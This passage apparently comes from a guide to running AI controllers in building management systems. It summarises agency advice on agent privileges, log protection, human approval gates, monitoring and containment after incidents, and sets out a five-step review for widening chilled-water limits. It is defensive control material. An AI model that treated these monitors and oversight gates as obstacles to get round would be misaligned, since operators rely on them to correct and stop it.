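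Where owners do use AI, the agencies want data pushed out of the OT network, so that the AI has no permanent way in. This suits their main example, software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, but an AI controller also has to send commands back. The checker could fetch the AI's proposals from a computer outside the BMS network, so that every connection starts from the inside.

The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Read strictly, this would rule out a controller that changes setpoints every five minutes, but the agencies also suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. That is close to an approved envelope with a few approval gates. They recommend set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and logs that record the AI under its own identity. Supplier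 contracts should let the operator turn AI features off and require the supplier to report signs that the AI can act wrongly.

Later guidance on language-model agents is stricter. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advised preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs, and setting an expiry time on any authority the agents delegate. In August, after an incident involving AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks and recommended that people review and approve what agents do. The May guidance is also meant for critical infrastructure, but it deals with agents in IT systems, so an owner has to judge which building tasks are low-risk. Moving a comfort setpoint within a tested envelope is probably low-risk, but cooling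 a server room probably isn't.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Two of its ten practices would suit any building: protecting the monitoring from interference, and checking that the containment works before an agent resumes after an incident. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 1 December the FBI also publicised Countershift, a six-step approach to protecting critical infrastructure.

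### Changing a limit

People can also weaken limits with the best of intentions, one reasonable request at a time. Suppose the AI controller's supplier asks to raise the office's highest chilled-water setpoint from 10 to 10.5°C. The change should go through five steps:

1. **Request.** The supplier states the present limit, the proposed one, the reason and the expected saving. The request also names the harm that the limit prevents, which here is damp rooms.
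2. **Evidence.** The controls engineer looks up how humid the rooms became when the water was at 10°C. Energy savings are a reason to want the change, but they aren't evidence that it is safe.
3. **Second review.** Somebody who didn't make the request and gains nothing from the savings checks the evidence. The facilities manager, who answers for damp rooms, then decides.
4. **Retest.** The engineer backs up the system, makes the change, and tests setpoints of 10.4, 10.5 and 10.6°C. The engineer also reruns the search for situations with no legal command.
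5. **Rollback.** The old version stays ready to restore. The approval states what would trigger its return, such as any occupied room above 60% humidity for an hour, and sets a date for reviewing the change.

CISA's zero trust guide recommends a fuller version for OT, with separate reviews of engineering, safety, operations and maintenance, and a full backup immediately before and after every change. In a small building, one person may have to do several of these reviews, but that person should never be the one who requested the change.

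Rollback needs some care because the plant may be outside the old limit when that limit is restored. If the water is at 10.5°C, restoring the 10°C limit leaves the current setpoint above the maximum. The checker then has to lower the setpoint by 0.5°C, the largest step it allows. Reversing a bigger change would take several steps, and the operator should expect a breach until they are complete.

The evidence for loosening a limit should come from times when the plant was at that limit. Suppose the AI controller ran for 90 days last summer without a damp room, but the water reached 10°C on only six of them. By the calculation used for the 30-day trial, those six days are compatible with damp rooms on up to 39% of days at 10°C. It would be better to hold the water at 10°C on additional humid days, with somebody watching the humidity, before raising the limit.

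An owner may widen a limit when the margin is larger than the known errors justify, when a better sensor or new manufacturer's data supports a different figure, or when enough operation at the limit, in the relevant season, has shown that conditions stay well short of causing harm. If the AI controller keeps reaching a limit, that is a reason to examine the limit but not to widen it. Good operating results can't justify relaxing a limit that comes from a ventilation, fire or water-safety code. Such a limit should change only if the code changes or the facts used in the calculation change, for example because fewer people now use the room.

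Each request should also show the original limit and the total change from it. Three increases of 0.5°C would raise the chilled water limit from 10°C to 11.5°C, which the facilities manager might not have approved in one step. Limits should widen one at a time, so that if the rooms become damp, the engineer knows which change to reverse.

Tightening a limit can be quicker. An operator who sees a danger should be able to narrow a range or switch off the AI controller at once and do the paperwork the next day. The retest is still needed, in case the tighter limit conflicts with another one.
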